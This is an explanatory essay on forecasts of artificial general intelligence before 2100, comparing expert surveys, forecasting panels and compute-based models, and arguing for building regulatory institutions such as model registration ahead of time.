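# Whether artificial general intelligence could arrive before 2100, and the case for building regulatory institutions now

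## What is being forecast, and what would be built

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. Many forecasters think such a system will more likely than not exist before 2100, though their estimates of when differ by decades. Some people conclude that governments should build institutions to regulate AGI before it arrives, because setting up agencies and hiring expert staff takes time. Others reply that nobody knows the date or the form of the technology well enough to design good institutions for it.

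The dispute is about how likely AGI is by a given year and what a government should do given that likelihood. Two decision-makers can accept the same forecast and still make different choices, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation study drafted mostly by language models under human direction. A government official and a venture capitalist, for example, may weigh security against innovation differently, and they have different means of influencing either.

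### What counts as AGI

The field has no agreed definition of AGI, and views on how close it is differ widely as a result. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that some commentators deny that anyone will ever reach AGI, while Daniela Amodei, president of the AI developer Anthropic, has suggested that some commercial models already amount to a kind of AGI. She cites her company's model Claude, which she says codes about as well as Anthropic's top engineers. The paper also points out that many of the definitions come from companies that sell the models, and that each company tends to define AGI by its own product's strengths.

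It can be hard to decide whether a system with uneven abilities is AGI. Imagine one that proves publishable theorems and writes software as well as a senior engineer, but does some ordinary office work badly. It forgets in June what a client agreed to in March, and it loses track of which version of the budget the director approved. This example only mildly exaggerates the unevenness of real systems. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes current models as "jagged", strong in mathematics, in reading and writing, and in general knowledge, but poor in speed and long-term memory storage.

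OpenAI's founding charter refers to systems that can do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. A system that could do 60% of all paid work, measured by wages, would meet this definition, though it might not if work were measured by number of tasks or "most" were read as "nearly all". *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute report on a standing panel of AI experts and practised forecasters, uses a much stricter definition. It requires a commercially available system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. A system that met the standard in every other occupation but could handle only 80% of an office manager's tasks would not count as AGI.

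Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, whose work Sarma and colleagues summarise, instead split general intelligence into ten cognitive domains, adapt psychological tests to each, and compare the results with those of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The imagined system would get a percentage, lowered by its bad memory, and the reader would still have to decide what percentage is enough.

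More evidence about what the system can do would not resolve any of this. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives the example of researchers who claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time). Their critics largely agreed with them about what the model did but disputed whether it counted. A forecast date therefore means little without the wording behind it, which can change even within one document. A footnote to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary describes AGI as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a different standard from the 90th percentile in every occupation.

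### Neighbouring targets

Much of the survey evidence concerns two other targets, both called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 and asks about the harder one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This definition doesn't exempt physical tasks, so it is harder to meet than AGI. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used HLMI to mean machines that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical human. From here on, HLMI has the AI Impacts meaning.

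The second target in the AI Impacts surveys is full automation of labour, the point at which every occupation is fully automatable, which again means that machines could do it better and more cheaply than people. Both questions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" and exclude jobs where being human matters in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

Respondents to the latest survey put even odds on HLMI by 2042 but on full automation of labour only by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The gap is surprising because an occupation seems to be a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues had found a similar gap a year earlier and could not explain it. One of their guesses is that respondents disregarded the instruction and took full automation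 to mean that employers had actually replaced their workers. This mistake is easy to make, and Sarma and colleagues make it when they write that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability.

Transformative AI, by contrast, is defined by its effects. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Later modellers have often interpreted this as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. A system could qualify without being general if, say, it automated enough of scientific research, while a fully general system that its developer kept locked in a data centre would not.

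Because of that last possibility, Sarma and colleagues divide the arrival of AGI into three stages. First, the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Operational deployment follows, when businesses and the public use it in ordinary products and workflows. Societal transformation begins when the effects become measurable in productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states. The gaps between stages can be long, as when American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before the gains showed up in sector-wide productivity. They can also be short, because software spreads through the internet (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch) and a sufficiently capable AI system might help to deploy itself.

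A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Which prediction matters to a government depends on what it is planning. Retraining programmes can wait until the labour market starts to change, but security measures cannot. A model that can help someone build a weapon is dangerous as soon as it exists, which may be well before AGI.

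### How to read a timeline

People in the field call a forecast of AGI's arrival a timeline, and often state it as a single year. A full timeline is a curve that gives, for each year, the forecaster's probability that AGI will have arrived by the end of that year. Because this probability is cumulative, the curve can level off but never fall. Surveyors do not ask respondents to draw the whole curve. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of year and probability, fitted a smooth curve to the three points, and then averaged the curves across respondents.

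The median, the year in which the curve crosses 50%, is a convenient summary but leaves out much of the forecast. In that survey, the averaged curve for HLMI crossed 50% in 2047 but had already reached 10% in 2027, so a planner who heard only "2047" would miss the 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. Some curves have no median because they never reach 50%, such as that of a forecaster who thinks there is a 40% chance that AGI ever arrives.

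Some surveys ask forecasters how likely AGI is before a limit such as 2100, and when it will arrive if it arrives before then. The conditional median is the year by which a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of having arrived, assuming it arrives before the limit. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel both questions in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert gave a conditional median of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

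"80% before 2100" and "median 2050" can sound like rival forecasts, one cautious and one bold. They are two parts of the same one. To get the plain probability for any year, multiply the conditional probability by 80%:

| Year | Chance of arrival by then, if AGI comes before 2100 | Plain chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

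A forecaster with these views thinks AGI by 2050 is somewhat less likely than not. The unconditional median falls where the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which is around 2057 if we assume a straight line between the known points. Anyone who quotes 2050 as "the year experts expect AGI" has left out the condition and is giving a date about seven years too early.

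The institute reports the median answer to each question separately, so the last column shows the forecast of a hypothetical panellist who gave the median answer every time. Panellists were forecasting whether more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists, which is a proxy for whether it does. The remaining 20% covers AGI arriving after 2100, never arriving, or arriving by 2100 without majority agreement because the panel still disputes the definition.

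### Rules, and what rules need in order to work

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues that most debate about governing AI concerns substantive rules about what developers or users may or must do. She wants more attention on legal infrastructure, meaning the institutions and processes governments use to make such rules and put them into effect.

Cars show the difference. Speed limits and emissions standards are substantive rules, but they would be of little use if the police could not tell one car from another or find out who owned it. So the law requires owners to register their vehicles, and each vehicle has a unique identification number. The register does not determine how fast anyone may drive, and legislators can keep using it decades later if they lower the speed limit, introduce a new safety inspection or order the recall of a faulty model.

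Company registration helps the courts in a similar way. A business has to file a name and an address where it can be served with legal papers, so a customer with a grievance can sue without having to find the shareholders. Legislators and judges decide separately which grievances deserve compensation, and they can keep revising those decisions. Hadfield also cites professional registers, from which the state can strike off a doctor or a stockbroker who breaks the standards of the trade. Her general principle is that you can't regulate what you can't see, so she would have developers register frontier AI models with the government.

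Regulatory infrastructure in the wider sense also includes agencies, their legal powers, their expert staff and the procedures they follow. Infrastructure and rules overlap, since a duty to register is itself a requirement on developers, and under Hadfield's scheme officials could halt a model's use by suspending its registration. The useful difference is how much legislators need to know first. They need only think they may want to know who is building what to require registration, whereas capping a dangerous capability requires a view about which capabilities are dangerous and how to measure them.

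### The argument for building now

The case for starting to build regulatory institutions before AGI exists rests on four premises, reconstructed here from Hadfield and the RAND researchers. Each supplies parts of the argument, but neither sets it out in this form.

1. There is an appreciable chance of AGI within the planning range of governments, that is, within the two or three decades over which they already plan pensions, power grids and warships.
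2. Regulatory institutions take years to build. Their lead time, from the decision to create one to the day it can do its job, is long enough that a government which waits for AGI to appear will have nothing ready.
3. Being late costs much more than being early.
4. People can design useful institutions before anyone knows what AGI will look like.

If all four hold, governments should start building now. Each premise carries weight, and rejecting one of them leads somewhere different from rejecting another.

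Someone who denies the first premise has to claim that the chance of AGI within the planning range is small enough to ignore. Believing that AGI is probably far off isn't enough, since the imaginary panellist in the table has a median of about 2057 and still gives a 20% chance by 2039. If the chance is small enough to ignore, AGI gives governments no reason to build regulatory institutions today, though existing AI systems might.

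If the second premise is false and a government could set up a competent agency in six months, waiting would do almost no harm. Officials would need only to agree on warning signs and watch for them. Sarma and colleagues suggest some, such as AI systems that complete multi-week software projects on their own. But long lead times can also weaken the argument. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years, and if they are right, an institution that takes ten years to build would come too late. The RAND researchers concede that events may overtake much of the preparation in that case, but they treat this as a reason to hurry.

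The third premise determines how large a chance counts as "appreciable" in the first. Let p be the probability that AGI arrives before a government that waited could be ready, L the harm from being caught late, and E the harm from having built too early. In the simplest version, building now is the better bet when p × L > (1 − p) × E, that is, when p > E / (E + L). If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, and a government should wait unless AGI is more likely than not to arrive before it could be ready. If being late is nine times as harmful, the threshold drops to 10%. Someone who denies the third premise would therefore need forecasts that are both high and trustworthy to justify building now.

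A person can accept the first three premises, that AGI may be coming, that institutions are slow, and that acting late would do serious harm, yet deny the fourth, that anything designed today would be useful when AGI arrives. This is the least comfortable position to hold. Building early would then mean paying for the wrong agency and perhaps having to dismantle it before building the right one. A government in that position can only fund research into what AGI will look like, or try to slow the technology down until somebody knows.

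## What surveys and forecasting panels say about AGI before 2100

Nobody can measure the chance of AGI by 2050, so most published figures come from asking people. Researchers have run such surveys since at least 2012, and their samples have grown from 170 people to nearly 3,000. Most of the groups surveyed expect AGI or something like it this century. Their predicted dates differ by decades, partly because the groups include different people and partly because small changes in a question can greatly change the answers.

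### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people who work in technology, according to the institute's launch report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). They answer a new survey every month, as do members of the public and a group of superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on short-range forecasting questions. Because the same people stay on the panel, the institute can repeat a question and see whether they have changed their minds.

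The eighth survey, or wave, ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and used the strict 90th-percentile definition of AGI. Two details of that definition affect the forecast dates. The system must be commercially available, so one that a company keeps for its own use does not count. It must also outperform the professionals of 2025, so the standard does not rise if AI makes lawyers and engineers much better at their jobs.

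The Forecasting Research Institute reports similar forecasts from experts, chosen for their knowledge of AI, and superforecasters, chosen for their accuracy. Both groups gave a median 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The experts' answers therefore imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the superforecasters' imply the same chance by 2047.

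Multiplying medians is only approximate, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose the panel had three members. Ana gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 90% chance of arriving by 2050. Ben's answers are 80% and 30%, and Chloe's are 100% and 50%. The median answers are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the three members' own chances of AGI by 2050 are 45%, 24% and 50%, with a median of 45%. Multiplying the medians would be exact if the members ranked in the same order on both questions, with those surest that AGI is coming also expecting it soonest. That pattern is plausible but surely not perfect, so the 40% could easily be a few points off.

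In the same wave, the institute asked how much AI will matter by 2040, using forecaster Nate Silver's ten-level scale of technologies. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave AI a 24% chance of being at level 9 and an 11% chance of being at level 10. Together, that is a 35% chance of an effect at least as large as agriculture's, which would count as transformative AI, compared with about 20% for AGI by 2039. Some of the difference is statistical, since a few very high answers can pull up an average. The difference is also plausible because AI could transform the economy while still doing some occupations badly, which the panel's definition of AGI doesn't allow.

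The institute had asked the same question nine months earlier. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, so the panel has become more impressed by AI, but gradually. Wave 9, which the institute describes in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered catastrophes, cybercrime and government restrictions on AI models. Its announced topics do not include a new date for AGI.

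### Forecasting what the panel will say

The institute asked whether most panellists will agree that AGI exists because somebody has to decide whether the event happened before forecasters can be scored. No instrument can detect AGI, but a vote of the panel at least gives a definite result.

The institute was criticised for how it reported the first-wave results from this method. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030 and estimated what percentage of the panel would, at that time, choose each one as the best match. The institute then announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the survey hadn't asked panellists for the probability of each scenario. Someone who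 expects 30% of the panel to choose "slow" should answer 30%, whether they are 51% or 99% sure of it. Similarly, a candidate whom pollsters expect to get 55% of the vote may be 80% or 90% likely to win.

One of the institute's researchers replied that forecasting a group's judgement is an established technique that lets the institute reward accuracy on questions that otherwise have no clear answer. He defended presenting the results as probabilities, provided the institute said that they concerned the "best matching" scenario. The institute nevertheless changed its wording, and by 2 December 2025 the report said that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario, which is what the experts had been asked to estimate.

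The AGI question in wave 8 avoids this mistake because the institute asked for the probability that a majority will agree. To use the critic's example of a volcano, someone who thinks an eruption is 49% likely can answer 49% when asked for the probability that most volcanologists will say in 2050 that the volcano has erupted. If the question were instead what percentage of volcanologists will say so, the sensible answer would be close to 0% or 100%, which would reveal little about how likely an eruption is.

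AGI is harder to recognise than an eruption, though, so panellists have to forecast both the technology and how their colleagues will classify it. A system might meet the standard while half the panel is still debating whether it outperforms the best architects, or a majority might accept a system that falls short in a few occupations that nobody checked. For a date as late as 2080, much of the present panel will have retired or died, so panellists are forecasting the opinions of successors who haven't been chosen yet. These weaknesses probably matter less than they appear to. If the panel took three years to recognise AGI, the median would be three years too late, which is a small error compared with the 26-year width of the experts' own middle range, from 2039 to 2065.

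The same post also complained that the scenarios offered no option for stalled progress, which the change of wording did not address. Even the slow scenario had AI handling about half of all eight-hour freelance software jobs by the end of 2030 and household robots loading dishwashers in some homes. The critic feared that this would anchor people, making large advances seem the minimum to expect. The institute's researcher answered that panellists who expected slower progress could still choose the slow scenario as the "best matching" one, and added that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. The AGI question leaves less room for such anchoring because panellists could give any probability and any year.

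### Surveys of AI researchers since 2012

Earlier surveys show how expectations have changed, although their targets differ slightly. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked 170 people by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of machines that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical human. They told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption" and allowed them to answer "never". *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports median answers of 2022, 2040 and 2075.

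The average year given for even odds was 2081, much later than the median. The form accepted any year up to 5000, and a few answers in the far future can make the average decades later. They don't affect the median this way, which is why nearly all later surveys use some form of median.

Toby Walsh, a computer scientist, pointed out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts, drawn from the 100 most cited authors in AI. The largest group, 72 people, came from a conference on AGI, and people who choose to work on AGI may be more inclined to think it is near. The results for each group partly support his point. The conference group's median date for even odds was 2040, compared with 2050 for the highly cited authors. The mix of respondents therefore probably brought the overall date forward by up to about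 ten years, but even the highly cited authors expected such machines by mid-century.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters when Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The question was part of its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where participants made forecasts and then tried to change each other's minds. The median superforecaster gave roughly a 20% chance by 2050 and 75% by 2100. In the spring of 2026, the superforecasters on LEAP gave about 40% by 2047 and 80% by 2100. The comparison is loose because a different group of people answered and a panel had replaced Bostrom as judge. Still, the chance by mid-century had about doubled in four years, while the chance by 2100 had hardly changed.

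AI Impacts has the longest series of surveys of researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. It has surveyed them four times, most recently for *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The table gives the forecast dates from each round for HLMI and for full automation of labour.

| Date asked | Respondents | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
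| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The surveyed researchers' forecast date for HLMI stayed roughly fixed for six years, then moved sharply earlier. Portfolio calculates that they put HLMI 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away by the end of 2024. Most of the change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 2023 survey also widened the sample from two publication venues to six, as Grace and colleagues explain, so a comparison with earlier rounds has to allow for a different population. The 2024 survey drew on six venues again, and the forecast date still moved five years earlier.

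For that latest round, the surveyors wrote to 19,874 email addresses and got 2,052 replies, about 10%. They dropped the people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. The result could be wrong in either direction if the people who replied differed from those who didn't. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have made the method look less robust than it is. One known gap is that the companies building frontier models now publish less in the venues from which the sample comes, so their researchers are probably underrepresented. If those researchers share their employers' expectations, their absence makes the survey's dates later.

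The answers are also old. AI Impacts collected them in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, so "2042" is what researchers thought before nearly two years of further progress. A planner would be mistaken to treat it as a current forecast, though it is hard to say by how much.

### A gap of 69 years

The last column of the table is much harder to explain than the one before it. In 2023 the two dates were 69 years apart, even though machines that meet the HLMI standard should be able to do the work of every occupation. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, wondered in *AI Impacts Survey* whether researchers really thought the world would go generations without making full use of such machines, including two generations in which machines did the AI research.

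The gap was 104 years in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024, so it isn't a fluke of one sample. To keep the questionnaire short, the surveyors randomly assign some respondents questions about tasks and others questions about occupations. The gap is therefore between the average answers of two different groups, and it doesn't show that individual researchers hold contradictory beliefs.

The preceding questions may explain part of the gap. Before respondents were asked about full automation, they considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about why machines would struggle with that occupation is likely to make people give a later date for "all occupations". The question about "every task" has no such list of jobs, so people may picture tasks that machines already do well. AI Impacts leaves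 the cause open, and respondents may also have confused feasibility with adoption.

A smaller effect of the same kind occurs within each question. The surveyors gave some respondents a probability and asked for the year, and gave others a year and asked for the probability. Answers from the second group tend to imply later dates. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains how the team combined both kinds of answer, 1,714 in all, into a single curve for HLMI. The combined date therefore depends on how many people got each version.

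All this suggests that many researchers have no settled date in mind. They seem to work one out when asked, using whatever the question brings to mind, so a different question can produce a different date. In the 2022 survey, nearly any pairing of a year with a probability roughly matched some respondent's view. It would be a mistake to treat either 2047 or 2116 as what experts really believe.

Tom Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) handles the problem by pooling the 2023 answers to the two questions, one about tasks and the other about occupations. It also shows that the published curves depend on many judgements, such as what shape to fit to each person's three answers and how to combine the results. The pooled answers give a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, while the HLMI question alone gives 50% by 2047. A reader who takes the wording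 effect seriously should therefore be considerably less confident of AGI by mid-century than the usual headline suggests.

The question's wording affects the dates for a 10% chance much less than the dates for even odds. Grace and colleagues report that respondents in 2023 gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation of labour a 10% chance by 2037. That gap is ten years, compared with 69 years for even odds. Comparing the 10% dates is often more useful to someone deciding whether to prepare.

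How useful these surveys are to a government depends on how harmful it would be to build institutions too early or too late. Arrival by about 2050 can serve as a rough stand-in for arrival before a government that waited could be ready. If being late is nine times as harmful as being early, the threshold for building now is 10%, and Adamczewski's pooled 20%, LEAP's 40% and the HLMI question's 50% or more all exceed it. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. Only the HLMI question gives a high enough figure to meet that, and asking about occupations instead could reverse the decision. Framing effects are therefore a serious problem for a government whose threshold is near 50%, but a minor one if its threshold is near 10%.

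A 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which the critic of LEAP also cites, found a more extreme framing effect. When asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, people gave a median of 5%. When asked for it as "1 in X", with examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, they gave 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. The institute's researcher reasonably objected that this is a special difficulty with very small probabilities. Few people have any feel for the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million, whereas they are used to numbers like 40% and 80% from talking about the weather. Still, the example shows that a careful survey firm can get two incompatible answers to one question, and that asking it only one way would not have revealed the problem. It does not show that LEAP's AGI figures could be wrong by anything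 like that factor.

Forecasts can also differ because of what they assume. Müller and Bostrom, like the AI Impacts surveyors, told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That rules out a major war and arguably a government-ordered halt to AI development. Without this assumption, the chance of AGI by a given year should be a little lower than these surveys suggest, and how much lower depends partly on what governments do.

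### Open forecasting sites and recent polls

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who takes part, gives much earlier dates. On 26 July 2026, its median forecasts were August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900. Each question has a list of tests that a single system must pass. The harder list includes a long conversation in which judges try to identify the machine, and assembling a complicated model car from its instructions. LEAP has no equivalent of this physical test. But both Metaculus lists require far less than outperforming strong professionals in every office occupation, so the 2032 date on Metaculus and the 2050 date on LEAP don't directly conflict.

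The forecasters also differ. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and those who choose questions about AGI may be more excited about it than most. The critic of LEAP considers the site generally too optimistic about AI. Yet even Metaculus users did not expect a general household robot until 2032, later than dishwasher-loading robots appear in LEAP's supposedly slow scenario.

An October 2026 poll by the publication Cybernews shows how far a loose definition of AGI can bring forecast dates forward. It described AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Of 103 researchers, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% within three to five, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian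 news report. Two thirds therefore expected AGI by about 2031 or thought it already existed, while only 3.9% thought it impossible. With so few respondents, each figure could be off by about eight points, and the poll is weak evidence of what researchers in general think. It does show why LEAP's question is hard to settle by vote, since people who had seen the same systems disagreed about whether AGI had arrived.

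More than half of the same researchers, 52.4%, said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Since two thirds put AGI within five years or in the past, at least 18% must have given both answers. Some researchers therefore think present methods are not enough without expecting AGI to be far off.

Some prominent forecasters have shortened their timelines since wave 8 closed in May. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, written after METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had reported on the pace of work inside Anthropic, Mowshowitz describes new and earlier forecasts from the AI Futures Project and the researcher Paul Christiano. Mowshowitz himself thought it somewhat less than 50% likely that a system could fully automate AI research in 2027. A handful of people who follow the subject closely and publish their views are no substitute for a panel, but their forecasts give a reason to suspect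 that the LEAP experts would answer differently if the institute asked again. Another reason is that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress most, as Benjamin Todd found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

### The forecasts side by side

Each date below is the year by which AGI has an estimated 50% chance of arriving, unless the table gives another probability. LEAP's years assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the figures in brackets are the probabilities without that assumption.

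| Source | What has to happen | Date asked | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Machines do most professions as well as a typical human | 2012–13 | 2040; 90% by 2075 |
| Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters | Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 2022 | About 20% by 2050, 75% by 2100 |
| Grace and colleagues | HLMI | 2023 | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | Full automation of labour | 2023 | 2116 |
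| Adamczewski | HLMI and full automation of labour, pooled | 2023 | 20% by 2048, 80% by 2103 |
| Portfolio, on the AI Impacts survey | HLMI | December 2024 | 2042 |
| Portfolio, on the AI Impacts survey | Full automation of labour | December 2024 | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | April–May 2026 | 80% before 2100; 2050 if so (40% by 2050) |
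| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | April–May 2026 | 80% before 2100; 2047 if so (40% by 2047) |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" passes a list of tests | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" passes a harder list | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Playtech, on the Cybernews poll | A wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person | October 2026 | 22% say it exists; a further 44% expect it within five years |

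## Century-long forecasts from computing power and from base rates

In 2020 and 2021, two researchers at Open Philanthropy tried to calculate the chance of advanced AI this century instead of asking people for their opinions. Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system and when somebody could afford it, and arrived at about 80% by 2100. Tom Davidson arrived at 20% by looking at how long researchers had tried to build AGI without success. Both figures are now out of date, because computing has grown much faster than Cotra assumed and Davidson has since built a model more like hers. The gap between them is still instructive because it comes mostly from what each author left out.

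### What it would cost to train a brain

Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) concerns transformative AI, defined by its effect on the world. Developers train a modern AI model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, and the training software adjusts the model's internal settings, called parameters, to make a good answer more likely next time. Every attempt uses computation, so the cost of training depends on the model's size, the number of attempts it needs and the length of each attempt. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) explains how Cotra estimated this cost.

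To estimate the model's size, she started from the human brain, which has about 100 trillion synapses (connections between nerve cells), and treated each synapse as roughly equivalent to one parameter. GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, had 175 billion parameters, less than 0.2% of the brain's synapse count. She then assumed that a transformative model would have to be ten times as big as a brain, in case engineered designs are less efficient than evolved ones.

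Technical reviewers disputed the length of each attempt more than any other part. Telling a cat from a dog takes about a second of thought, so a million attempts take 12 days. A million attempts at an hour-long puzzle take 114 years, and a scientific paper takes months to write even once. But a model may not need to practise on whole papers, because one that has learned to add a good next sentence to a half-finished essay can write the entire essay by repeating that step.

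Cotra made several estimates of the computation needed for training, called "biological anchors". Some were for short, medium and long tasks. Others used biological quantities, such as the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. The highest used all the computation performed by all animals over the course of evolution, on the theory that training might have to repeat the work of natural selection. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she spread 90% of the weight over these estimates and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

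Cotra then projected when someone could afford the training. Karnofsky puts the 2021 price of the hardest kind at around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. Cotra expected the largest AI budgets to reach $1 trillion or more eventually. With a $1 trillion budget, this training would still be a million times too expensive, so cheaper chips and better algorithms would have to close the gap. The cost would have to halve about 20 times, which takes 40 years if it halves every two years and 20 years if it halves every year. A modest error in the rate of progress can therefore move the date by decades.

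Cotra combined the anchors and estimated the chance that somebody could afford to train the system at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. The evolution anchor alone gave about 50% by 2100. Building the system would take a little longer.

Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, become more hopeful that training on short tasks would be enough, and been surprised by how fast AI was improving. She also listed reasons transformative AI might take longer, including regulation.

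### Can an estimate this rough still set a limit?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, rejected the whole approach. Scott Alexander's *Bio Anchors* (2022) picks out his two most persuasive objections. The first is that the amount of computation in brains doesn't indicate how much an AI system needs. The second is that AI advances through unpredictable changes of method, which no smooth curve for "better algorithms" can capture. For example, nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 and many people could by 1920, but a steady trend in the price of parts did not cause the change. Yudkowsky also thought AI would arrive earlier than Cotra expected, because researchers would look hard for a method that needed less computation and find one.

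A more recent critique, *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), objects to the averaging. Rough estimates often work well because errors partly cancel. If you multiply five guesses that are each wrong by a factor of two, the result will typically be wrong by a factor of about five. But the critique points out that this works only if every guess is roughly right. Over 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor belongs to nematodes, which are tiny worms, and the critic doubts that their nervous systems have any bearing on how humans evolved. If an anchor has nothing to do with the quantity being estimated, averaging it with others does not help. David Roodman had a related worry when he reviewed a draft in April 2020. According to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, his main criticism was of its "ecumenical" approach.

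Karnofsky accepts most of the specific criticisms, but in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* he says they miss the method's main use, which is to estimate roughly how late transformative AI is likely to arrive, leaving open how early it could come. Even if human brains reason in some way that no present method can match, natural selection found that way, so a computer search on the scale of evolution should be able to find it again. Karnofsky regards the assumption that such a search is needed as very conservative, since machine learning improves far faster than natural selection, and it still gives even odds of transformative AI by 2100.

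This is a good answer to Yudkowsky. If researchers find a method that needs less computation, AI comes sooner, and the limit on how late it can arrive still holds. It is a weaker answer to Jennifer Lin, who argued in a 2022 external review that nobody knows how to specify a set of possible designs that contains a general intelligence and is also practical to search. Without that, a company could buy as much computation as evolution used and have nothing useful to run on it. Karnofsky concedes a version of this point when he writes that it may be prohibitively difficult to have a model practise the key tasks an enormous number of times. The anchors therefore limit how long computing power will be the obstacle, but not how long other obstacles will last, though several decades of plentiful computing and strong commercial incentives would give researchers a good chance of overcoming them.

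### How computing outran the forecast

Cotra's inputs are easier to check than her conclusion. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, uses John Crox's comparison of her assumptions with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Effective compute is the amount of computation available for training multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Cotra expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year. She was close on spending and on the price of chips. Most of the error was in algorithmic efficiency, which she assumed would rise about 30% a year but which tripled every year.

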